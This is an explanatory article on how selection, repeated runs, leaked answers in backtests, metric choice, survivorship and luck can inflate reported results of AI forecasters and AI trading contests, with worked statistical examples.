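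Selection can also strengthen a negative result. The same paper tried replacing the model's own judgment with explicit Bayesian calculations, in which the model rated how well each piece of evidence fitted each outcome. The author tested eight versions on 80 questions and gave each one the tuning constant that worked best on those questions. The best version still scored only 65.7, against 70.4 for the ordinary method. Tuning on the test questions favored the Bayesian versions, so an unlucky choice of constant cannot explain their lower scores.

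Earlier experiments had shown large gains from the summary with another model, Kimi K2.5. But that model submitted forecasts on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it, and failed runs were scored as forecasts of 50%. Much of the apparent improvement in forecasting could therefore have come from fewer failures. The paper explains why it leaves these results out of its main comparison, so readers know that the author tried the model.

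### Repeated runs

Running the same variant again counts as another try, because its forecasts can change. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecaster built on a small open model twice on 500 questions, changing only the random seed. The probabilities moved by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of forecasts crossed 50%, even though each was already the median of five answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts of the same market question had an average standard deviation between runs of 9.4 points without a running summary and 3.0 points with one.

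Forecasts on a single question can vary much more between runs. The same paper's forecaster predicted five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In one run, the model inferred that the site used static map images, which can take years to change, and gave 28%. The name did not appear. That run's Brier score was 0.08, while the average forecast scored 0.32, but nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust.

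Averaging runs brings a gain that a developer can expect to see again. Suppose the forecasts for a question have standard deviation s between runs. A single run's expected Brier score is then s² worse than that of an average of unlimited runs, and an average of K runs is only s²/K worse. Averaging K runs therefore gains

s² × (1 − 1/K)

The ten-run averages described earlier show how large s can be. The forecaster built on GPT-5.1 gained 0.010, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Bridgewater's system gained 0.0042, which implies about 7 points.

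Picking the best complete run may seem to help as much as averaging the runs, but the gain is luck. If the runs' errors are independent across n questions, a run's overall Brier score has a standard deviation of roughly 2s√(B/n), where B is the typical Brier score. With s = 0.10, B = 0.15 and 250 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.005, so the best of ten runs appears about 0.0075 better than a typical run. Averaging all ten would improve the score by 0.009. With only 64 questions, the best of ten would appear 0.015 better and seem to beat averaging.

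On new questions, the average of ten runs should keep its advantage, because the developer can run the forecaster ten times again. Metaculus's own bots use a similarly repeatable procedure, combining five forecasts. A developer can't select the best run in advance for a new question, because they learn which run was best only after the outcomes are known. A developer who has run a forecaster several times can report the average of the runs' scores to describe the performance of a single run, or the score of the averaged forecasts to describe that of the combined system.

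### Checkpoints and random seeds

When developers train a model to forecast, they save checkpoints along the way and may repeat the training with different random seeds. They can keep a good checkpoint and test it again, unlike a lucky run, so it is legitimate to choose the best one using development questions.

Three training seeds with twenty checkpoints each give 60 candidates. Suppose they are equally good, their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and each score has a standard error of 0.0095, as in the earlier example with 250 questions. The candidate with the best score would then appear about 0.007 better than it is. Always taking the final checkpoint, or fixing a stopping rule before testing, would remove the choice among checkpoints. Reporting the average and spread across seeds would show whether the training method works reliably or had one lucky outcome.

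Published summaries of trained forecasters often omit such details. Metaculus reports that the company Mantic trained an open-weight model, raising its score on past tournament questions from 38.6 to 45.8. It also reports that Foresight-32B, from the company Lightning Rod, had a Brier score of 0.179 on held-out questions, against 0.211 for a larger model that relied on prompting. Metaculus does not give the number of checkpoints or seeds tried for either result. For Foresight-32B, that number matters less than the use of held-out questions, provided that those questions played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

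Forecasts submitted before the outcomes are known provide a harder test. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared Foresight-32B's ForecastBench entries with a simple baseline of market prices and historical frequencies on 100 market questions and 100 data questions. Foresight-32B scored 1.5 Brier index points lower than the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training may have improved the model, as the held-out result suggests, without making it better than this baseline.

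### Ensemble members

An ensemble combines forecasts from several models or bots. Ten candidates can form 1,013 different ensembles of two or more. Most of these overlap heavily, but a developer who compares their scores on the reported questions will still find one that scored well by luck.

Metaculus used separate questions to choose its team of ten spring bots, and afterwards examined how other team sizes would have done against the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.5 points a question, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. A team of four did best, and teams larger than ten did worse. Metaculus kept the ten-bot team as its main result and said that the differences between the small teams were too noisy to interpret. The comparison was a useful check, but switching to four bots after seeing the scores would have given Metaculus another chance to get a better result by luck.

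There are good reasons to expect combining forecasts to help, but the evidence for particular combinations is weaker. Metaculus rates the case for combining three to seven diverse runs as strong, citing among other things a four-model combination from Mantic that nobody had yet tested live. In the spring survey, bots that combined several forecasts scored slightly lower than others (r = −0.19). Mixing different models also had a slight negative correlation with score (r = −0.10), but neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

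### Recalibration after the forecasts

The final choice is how much to adjust the finished probabilities. A developer can take the amount from theory, as Bridgewater did, or fit it to development questions and apply it unchanged to new ones. Fitting it to the reported questions amounts to trying every possible adjustment and publishing the best.

Recalibration can change which forecaster appears to be ahead. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0934, better than the crowd, but the crowd's forecasts did not receive the same adjustment, so the comparison was no longer on equal terms. In an informal check, the researcher Danny Halawi found that the result did not replicate on other questions. Metaculus also considers it plausible that answers leaked.

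An adjustment that helps one forecaster may not help another. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in two Metaculus tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, recalibration helped Kimi K2.5 slightly but did not clearly help Gemini 3.1 Pro overall. Spring 2026 bots that used code to push their probabilities towards 0% or 100% tended to score lower than others (r = −0.30, p = 0.055). If newer models hedge less than older ones, a correction fitted to last year's forecasts could make this year's forecasts overconfident.

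## Choosing among questions, dates and metrics

A developer who has settled on one forecaster and run it only once can still choose what to report. The score depends on whether it covers elections or sports, spring or summer, and on the scoring rule. Each of these scores is another try, and it takes very little effort because it requires no new forecasts.

### A winning category by chance

Suppose an AI forecaster answers 250 questions, 25 in each of ten categories, and its true Brier score is 0.03 worse than the crowd's in every category. If the score differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.0095 for all 250 questions and 0.03 for one category. The forecaster will almost certainly lose overall, because its deficit is more than three standard errors. The table shows a typical set of category results, with luck represented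 by the average values of ten sorted draws from a normal distribution.

| Category | Luck | Observed lead over the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | −0.011 | −0.041 |
| Wars | +0.020 | −0.010 |
| Share prices | −0.030 | −0.060 |
| Economy | +0.004 | −0.026 |
| Sports | −0.004 | −0.034 |
| Health | +0.046 | +0.016 |
| Technology | −0.046 | −0.076 |
| Climate | +0.011 | −0.019 |
| Entertainment | −0.020 | −0.050 |
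| Courts | +0.030 | 0.000 |
| All questions | 0.000 | −0.030 |

The developer could truthfully report that the forecaster beat the crowd on health questions. Each of the ten independent categories has a 16% chance of showing a lead, so the chance of at least one lead is 82%.

A significance test would rule out most claims of this kind. A one-sided 5% test requires a lead of 0.049 in a category, and this forecaster would reach that in at least one category only about 4% of the time. But if the forecaster were exactly as good as the crowd, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false "significant" lead, the same as for ten independent variants.

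These calculations apply when the developer picks the category after seeing the scores. If the developer had named health beforehand, there would be only one try, and the ordinary 5% test would be correct. A result in a category picked afterwards is a hypothesis to test on new questions. Developers can prove that they chose in advance by preregistering the category. A leaderboard with separate rankings by question type fixes the categories, but a developer can still choose which ranking to advertise.

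A plausible explanation for a subgroup result does not replace a test on new questions. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 resolved markets from the prediction site Polymarket, with and without letting models search old Reddit posts. For each topic, the researchers counted the wrong answers that searching corrected, subtracted the right answers it spoiled, and added up the results for eight models. The total was +16 for sports and −31 for entertainment. Most entertainment markets asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart, which few songs do, and Ye and colleagues think the models mistook fans' excitement for evidence. They may be right, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and one misleading market could count up to eight times because all the models answered it. New chart questions would provide a better test.

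### How a system "surpassed" the crowd

The best-known case of a favorable subset is in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Their system searched for news, summarized the articles and combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4. On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. According to the abstract, the system on average "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters, and in some settings surpasses it".

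Halawi and colleagues found those settings using 840 earlier questions that they had set aside for development. On these, the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. They then applied the three conditions to the test questions:

| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd |
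|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| First three of five forecast dates | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

Because the conditions came from separate questions, the lead of 0.007 in the last row is much more credible than a lead found by searching the test results. As the winner's curse predicts, the system's lead when the crowd was unsure fell from 0.047 on the development questions to 0.002 on the test questions. Requiring five articles made the system's deficit slightly larger than it was overall. The test questions were also newer, so selection may not explain all of the change.

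The lead is still weak evidence. Halawi and colleagues call it significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is 1.96. They also acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because they treat forecasts of the same question on different dates as independent. The crowd's score of 0.247 is barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the system beat the crowd on questions where the crowd knew very little. They suspect that their system hedges too much, which hurts its score little on such questions but a lot when the crowd is rightly confident.

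In September 2024 Nikos Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, criticized this and three other papers in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. They considered it by far the best of the four, but thought its title and conclusions could mislead readers. The paper had described two model families as beating the 50% baseline by a large margin when the Brier difference was more than 0.02, but described a system that trailed the crowd by 0.03 as near human level. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, because simple systems that forecast better than people would make much of its work obsolete.

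The authors also have a good case. They present the overall deficit as their main result and give the subset results in full. They argue that human forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and a user could apply all three conditions before knowing any outcome. The system was useful even where it was less accurate than the crowd, because averaging the two, with the crowd weighted four times as heavily, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. Whether the system came "near" the crowd also depends on the baseline. The best model without search scored 0.208, so the system closed about half the distance to the crowd. One listing of the conference version has a narrower abstract, in which the system surpasses the crowd "in a certain relaxed setting".

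The paper's appendix breaks the results down by eight topics and five platforms. The system had the better Brier score in only one of the thirteen subgroups, the platform INFER, which contributed four questions. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the topic results, which could be noise.

### Comparison groups and dates

Whether an AI forecaster beats humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of superforecasters, so a developer could describe similar results as either "better than humans" or "worse than experts". Crowd accuracy also varies by platform. FutureSearch cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus forecasts were noticeably more accurate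 than those on Manifold, a play-money market, on the same questions.

A generous definition of a tie can have the same effect as a weak opponent. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an earlier paper by Schoenegger and other colleagues, treated two groups of forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. FutureSearch pointed out that the human crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard it would also tie with someone who always answered 50%. The study had only 31 questions, and the equivalence test was not preregistered.

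The choice of dates matters partly because a model's knowledge goes out of date. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models relative to the crowd, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did noticeably better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score, even though none could have seen the answers in training. If a developer reports only the first few months after training, the score is genuine but will probably worsen as the model ages.

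Forecasts also differ in how long before the outcome they are made. In the study by Halawi and colleagues, the system trailed the crowd by 0.024 on the first three forecast dates and by 0.030 over all five, because the crowd improved faster as the outcome approached. Timing mattered less in the study by Ye and colleagues, where the scores of two small models barely changed when the forecast date moved from a quarter of the way through each market's life to the end.

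### Metrics that disagree

Two forecasters can swap places when the scoring rule changes. Suppose 100 unlikely events are possible and two of them happen. The crowd gave each event 0.1% and an AI forecaster gave each 5%:

| Metric | Crowd | AI forecaster | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share on the right side of 50%) | 98% | 98% | Tie |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0200 | 0.0205 | Crowd |
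| Log score (higher is better) | −0.139 | −0.110 | AI forecaster |

The log score penalizes the crowd heavily for treating the two events as almost impossible. The Brier score caps the penalty for any one miss at 1, so the AI forecaster's small errors on the other 98 events outweigh its advantage on those two.

Accuracy ignores confidence, so it often disagrees with the Brier score. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, searching Reddit reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 66.1% to 60.0% but improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.230. The model made more wrong predictions, but with less confidence. Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd on accuracy in three of the thirteen subgroups, but on the Brier score in only one. Accuracy is a poor main metric because it does not reward honest probabilities.

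A less useful forecaster can have better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% each to five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five favorites won instead of one in ten, but the forecast is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, which leaves less room to pick the most flattering metric.

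Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how far such choices can change a ranking. They kept the forecasting methods fixed and used the same sales data throughout, from an online marketplace for technicians. The company's existing method, which adjusts last year's figure for recent momentum, ranked second of 19 at forecasting total sales but 17th at forecasting sales to individual customers. Customers' ups and downs mostly cancel out in the total, so almost any method can forecast it well, while the methods differ more in how well they forecast sales to individual customers.

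Changing the metric also reordered the methods. For customers who bought only occasionally, the ranking by accuracy of single-number forecasts was almost unrelated to the ranking by quality of forecast ranges (correlation 0.02). Switching from totals to individual series again changed the rankings in Walmart sales data, where a similar simple method fell from first of seven to last. This effect was weaker in Australian tourism data, where the individual series were already smooth. The effect of changing the metric was less consistent, since the two rankings largely agreed in the Walmart data.

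Islam and Mohammed studied time series, so these effects may differ in size for forecasts of world events such as elections or wars. But developers of event forecasters face similar choices, such as whether to weight all questions equally or all topics equally.

### Questions that survive into a backtest

Developers who use backtests also select questions in a less obvious way, because they can include only questions with known answers. If 100 questions ask whether various events will happen before 2036, and five of the events happen in the first year, someone who collects resolved questions at the end of that year will find only those five, all answered "yes". The other 95 will still be open. On the five resolved questions, a forecaster who gave every event a sensible 30% would score 0.49, while one who always said yes would score a perfect 0.

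This is a form of survivorship bias, and Paleka and colleagues found it in real datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025), at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason. If a forecaster would otherwise score 0.25 on these questions, answering them perfectly would improve its overall score by about 0.01 in the first dataset and 0.025 in the second. Paleka and colleagues do not show that any forecaster gained this much. To exploit the pattern deliberately, a forecaster would have to detect that it was being backtested.

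Halawi and colleagues had guarded against a related problem. They made forecasts on several dates while each question was open, and spaced those dates using the question's official closing date. Using the actual resolution date would have hinted at the outcome, because early resolution usually means that the event happened.

To remove the bias, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest. This would exclude all 100 questions about events before 2036, including the five with known answers. A 2025 backtest would also exclude a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, because nobody could have confirmed "yes" until 2026, even though "no" was already confirmed. But this rule leaves fewer questions, which makes scores noisier.

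Questions written after the event from news articles have a different bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues (2025) is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate, subjectively by their own account, that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of the later four-option questions correctly, while random guessing would get 25%. Writing similar questions with the opposite answer helps, but the questions are often still too specific.

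Deliberate filtering can change results just as much. Ye and colleagues started with a pool of markets in which 83% had resolved "no", so they chose a set with nearly equal numbers of each answer. Someone who gave every market a 17% chance would score 0.14 on the full pool and 0.35 on the balanced set. They also kept only markets for which Reddit contained strong evidence beforehand, scored by how well the posts supported the side that won. This probably removed markets on which Reddit was misleading, which would make searching it look more useful than it is.

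### Why leaky forecasters win backtests

When developers choose among forecasters by backtest score, they tend to favor any that has access to leaked answers. Suppose ten variants are equally skilled, but one uses a search tool that leaks enough information to improve its Brier score by 0.024. On 250 questions, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.0095 as before, the leaky variant would rank first about 80% of the time. On 1,000 questions, it would rank first more than 99% of the time, because a larger sample makes it less likely that another variant scores higher by luck.

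Searches limited to old pages often leak later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for information on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using its date filter to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

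Some pages kept their original date after their owners updated them, such as a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches through 2023. Others had links to recent news next to an old article. Even missing information could give an answer away. For example, a timeline of US–Iranian conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war suggested that none had happened.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by giving the model gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages. Its Brier score was 0.24 with pages free of later information, the same as with no search, and 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract) with only the pages that contained major later information or the answer itself. This shows how much leaks can help, but not how much they inflate a typical backtest. All 93 questions were ones for which the search had found a page revealing the answer, and the leaky condition left out the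 far more numerous clean pages.

A leak doesn't have to reveal the whole answer to help a lot. Zhang and Stadie describe a leak as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. If the honest forecast is p and the outcome is y, the error shrinks from p − y to (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score improves by

(p − y)² × w(2 − w)

Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer, and moving it 30% of the way gives 51%. The benefit is largest when the honest forecast would have been far off, so a leaky forecaster can seem especially good at predicting surprises, which is the skill customers are likely to value most.

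Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, but with the outcomes included for only one copy. One document stating the answer improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The average improvement was 0.024, the figure used in the example of ten variants. Even the gain from one document is about three times Bridgewater's lead over superforecasters on ForecastBench.

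Developers often look for leaks from training data by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie found a decline on questions after the cutoff that shows this check can raise false alarms. They suggest comparing the model with one that could not have seen the answers. Using forecasts that related models had made in real time, they found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5, whose advantage dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff. They found no significant leakage in several other models, but their tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or more.

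El Lahib and colleagues recommend preventing leaks through search with stronger safeguards or stored copies of web pages from before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues warn that a modern search engine's ranking of old pages can still contain hints about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest using older or simpler search methods, although these may find less useful evidence.

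Good search can still help when the answers are hidden. Searching the frozen Reddit archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, though their choice of markets probably favored search. Forecasting questions that are still open avoids these leaks. Metaculus noted in May 2026 that most claims of bots matching the best humans came from backtests that nobody had reliably reproduced on large sets of open questions. The Pros then led its summer tournament by only 0.26 points, which is stronger evidence than a backtest because neither side could have looked up the answers.

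## Bold bets, vanished failures and trading profits

Forecasting open questions rules out leaked answers, but the public still hears mostly about the forecasters that did well. Suppose every developer built one AI forecaster, ran it once and reported the score truthfully. With enough developers, some would have excellent records by luck, and reporters and customers would notice those. The winner's curse would then apply to the whole field instead of to one developer's variants. This bias gets worse when some forecasters take big risks and when the unsuccessful ones disappear.

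### Betting to finish first

Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities on average, but a contest rewards the highest actual score, which can call for a different strategy.

Paleka and colleagues show this with a toy model. A hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. The hidden coin stands for something like an election, and flips of the second coin stand for the many questions that depend on it. Three forecasters predict a series of these flips. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives heads 50% every time. Two bold forecasters act as if they knew the hidden result, one giving heads 67% every time and the other 33%. The table shows their average log scores, where higher is better, and their chances of winning over 100 flips.

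| Forecast for heads | Score if heads is favored | Score if tails is favored | Expected score | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 | 48% |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 4% |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 | 48% |

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time, and forecasters must predict 100 flips in advance. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every flip, while a bold one guesses which coin it is and forecasts accordingly. Under a logarithmic score, the bold forecaster averages 0.06 more per flip than the honest one after a right guess and 0.17 less after a wrong one, so boldness lowers the expected score by about 0.06 per flip. That equals 6 points a question on Metaculus's scale, more than the gaps between leading bots and the Pros. But if bold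 forecasters have guessed each way, the honest one finishes first only if between 42 and 58 of the 100 flips land heads, and its chance of finishing first falls towards zero as the number of flips grows.

Some people forecast this way on purpose. In a 2022 contest, 508 entrants gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. The winner also preferred forecasts that few rivals shared, because a correct guess helps less in a contest when many others made it. The entrant in eighth place admitted to a similar strategy.

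Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether current AI forecasters bet like this, since models are not very consistent from one question to the next. But the same effect can occur without any forecaster intending it. If many models lean in different directions, the ones that happened to lean the right way will score highest, and a developer who picks the top model will tend to pick an overconfident one. Aldous (2019) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the winner of a large tournament may well not be among the most accurate forecasters. This can happen because less accurate forecasters are often more numerous and have noisier scores.

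People can mistake a large profit from one bet for a long record of good forecasts. Lake (2024), in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win*, reports that a trader on Polymarket made about $40 million by betting that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election. The trader may have had good reasons for the bet, but the election was one event, so the profit is weak evidence of skill at forecasting other events.

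### Forecasters that disappear

Companies tend to close or merge mutual funds that perform badly, so the average return of the remaining funds overstates how well investors did. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured this survivorship bias by following funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. They estimated that looking only at survivors overstated returns by about 0.9 percentage points a year. If the true return were 8% a year, that error would make savings after 20 years look about 18% larger than they were.

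Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample, because more funds have had time to fail. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) found in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* that the bias rose from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years.

AI forecasters can disappear much faster than mutual funds. Suppose 64 of them are exactly as good as the crowd, and each closes after its first losing season. About 32 will remain after one season, 16 after two and eight after three. Each of the eight can truthfully advertise three winning seasons. If a season's score has a standard error of 1.8 points, as in the spring 2026 team contest, the survivors' average lead over the crowd in those seasons is about 1.4 points a question, but their expected lead in the fourth season is zero.

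A forecaster can also drop out of view without closing. Its owner can stop publishing scores, relaunch it under a new name, or enter it in a contest anonymously and reveal the name only after a good result. Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, entered one trading contest as the "Mystery Model" and later became known as the winner. Anonymity would have let xAI keep quiet about a loss, though it might not have done so. The same model traded under a code name in another contest, and *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified it even though it had lost 20%.

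Public trading records could lack the best bots as well as the worst. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2026), expects anyone whose AI trading strategy starts working to keep it secret, because trading on it pays better than publicity. Companies that sell forecasts, by contrast, have a strong incentive to publicize a good record.

### From $35 to $2 million

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting start-up, at a conference. The founder said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Alexander later rounds the gain to 100,000 times the original money, but the figures imply about 57,000 times.

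How likely is such a gain for a trader with no edge, meaning one who always pays at least what a contract is worth on average? No combination of such bets can raise the trader's expected wealth above the original $35. Let p be the chance that the account ever reaches $2 million, and suppose that the trader stops there. The account can't fall below zero, so its expected value is at least p × $2,000,000. That can't exceed $35, so

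p ≤ 35 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1/57,000

This is an example of Ville's inequality. If a quantity can't be negative and its expected value never grows, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. The limit applies to any number of bets and any strategy, including one the trader changes along the way. A bold trader can get close to this limit by repeatedly staking the whole account on 50-cent contracts. Sixteen wins in a row would turn $35 into $2.3 million, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening at fair odds. A cautious trader with no edge would have a far smaller chance of reaching that amount.

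One trader with no edge who adds no money has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of making this gain. This is not the probability that the founder was lucky. If the trader adds money later, the $35 in the formula becomes the total of all deposits. If many people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. The table combines both effects, assuming that all the traders lack an edge and bet independently.

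| Total deposits per trader | Maximum chance for one trader | For at least one of 100 | For at least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 16% |
| $1,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 99% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 39% | over 99% |
| $100,000 | 5% | 99% | over 99% |

The number of traders to count is hard to determine. If only AI forecasting start-ups count, there may be dozens, and luck is a poor explanation for the gain from $35, if that gain is real. But Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $24 billion of trading in April 2026, according to The Free Press, so far more people may have tried risky strategies. The founder might have started the company, or attended the conference, because the bets had paid off. In that case the count should include everyone who would have done the same after a similar win.

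The gain would be much less surprising if the AI were skilled, although the account would have to grow almost fivefold each month. Suppose the AI buys 50-cent contracts that pay out 55% of the time, and stakes a tenth of the account on each, the fraction that maximizes long-run growth. The account would typically grow by about 0.5% per bet, so roughly 2,200 successive bets, or ten a day, would be enough. If the contracts paid out 60% of the time and the AI staked a fifth of the account, it would need only about 540 bets. Growth would be hardest near the end, when each bet would be $200,000 or more and few markets might have enough sellers at 50 cents.

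A reader can weigh skill against luck with a rough calculation. Suppose one in 100 of the people who tried had enough skill to have a 10% chance of reaching $2 million, and the rest had no edge but bet as boldly as possible. If the account started with $35 and that was the only deposit, there is about a 98% chance that the person who succeeded was skilled. If deposits totaled $10,000 and skilled traders still had a 10% chance of success, that probability falls to 17%. If deposits were only $35 but just one in 10,000 of those who tried was skilled, it falls to about 36%.

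The account's records therefore matter a great deal, but Alexander got the figures from the founder. A complete check would cover every deposit and withdrawal, any other accounts the founder had opened, and whether the AI chose the trades. The Wall Street Journal did review the records of another Kalshi trader, in a story republished by The Currency. This trader turned about $2,000 into $41,000, partly by betting on sports using a strategy developed with AI's help. This gain is better documented, but it is only about twentyfold. A trader with no edge could have up to a 5% chance of achieving that, so many unskilled traders could do it by luck.

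Alexander says he believes the founder for several reasons. People who extrapolate trends in AI had long expected it to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks large trading profits are what this would look like. The start-up FutureSearch, which in 2024 had criticized claims of superhuman forecasting, now said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall direction. It had reportedly done similarly well on Kalshi and Polymarket. Preseen's bot had also beaten every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions.

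The Market Pulse result is the strongest of these reasons because an outside organization ran the tournament and scored the forecasts. The general trend makes skill more plausible, but it can't confirm the size of any deposit. The two founders' claims support each other less than they seem to, since founders with good results are more likely to attend a forecasting conference and talk about their profits. Even a verified profit might not come from accurate forecasting, because, as Alexander notes, some prediction-market traders make money by exploiting questions whose official rules differ from their apparent meaning.

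### Trading contests between AI models

Public trading contests avoid some of these problems because the organizer fixes the starting money and publishes the losers' results too. The best-known is Alpha Arena, from the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

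Midway through the season, the top two models had looked far better, having more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, compares their results with a simulation of random trading that used similar leverage. A random trader did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. But the leader was the best of six models, and at least one of six independent random traders would do that well about 47% of the time.

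In the next season, held in November and December 2025, Nof1 had eight models trade assets tied to American technology stocks. Each model competed with $10,000 in each of four modes, giving 32 results. One mode gave the models an improved standard setup, one stressed protecting their capital, and one allowed high leverage. The fourth showed them their rank and gave them the goal of finishing first, as *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* explains. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, ThinkAdvisor reports, and the models together lost about a third of the money.

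Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59% in the mode that showed the rankings. Aigazine put that figure in a headline and gave the model's returns in the other three modes as 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both seasons, gives the gain for all four modes combined as 12.11%. The podcast Limitless advertised an episode with a "60% profit in just two weeks". The combined return is the best summary of the model's performance because it doesn't depend on choosing a mode afterwards, but it is still the best of eight models' results.

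Four of the six profitable results were Grok's, and this consistency counts in its favor. If the six had been distributed at random among the 32, the chance that any one model would get four would be about 0.3%. But the four accounts used the same model and traded similar assets in the same two weeks, so a single habit, such as trading rarely, could have helped all four. Grok made only 158 trades in its winning mode, while Qwen made 1,418.

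A different prompt might also have produced a different winner. According to Sina, Nof1 found that small changes in wording could greatly alter how often a model traded, how much it risked and whether it bet on rising or falling prices.

AI trading results look much worse when judged by the typical model instead of the winner. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests, and ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Chance alone can easily produce a profitable winner. If each of eight models independently had a 25% chance of a profit, at least one would make money 90% of the time.

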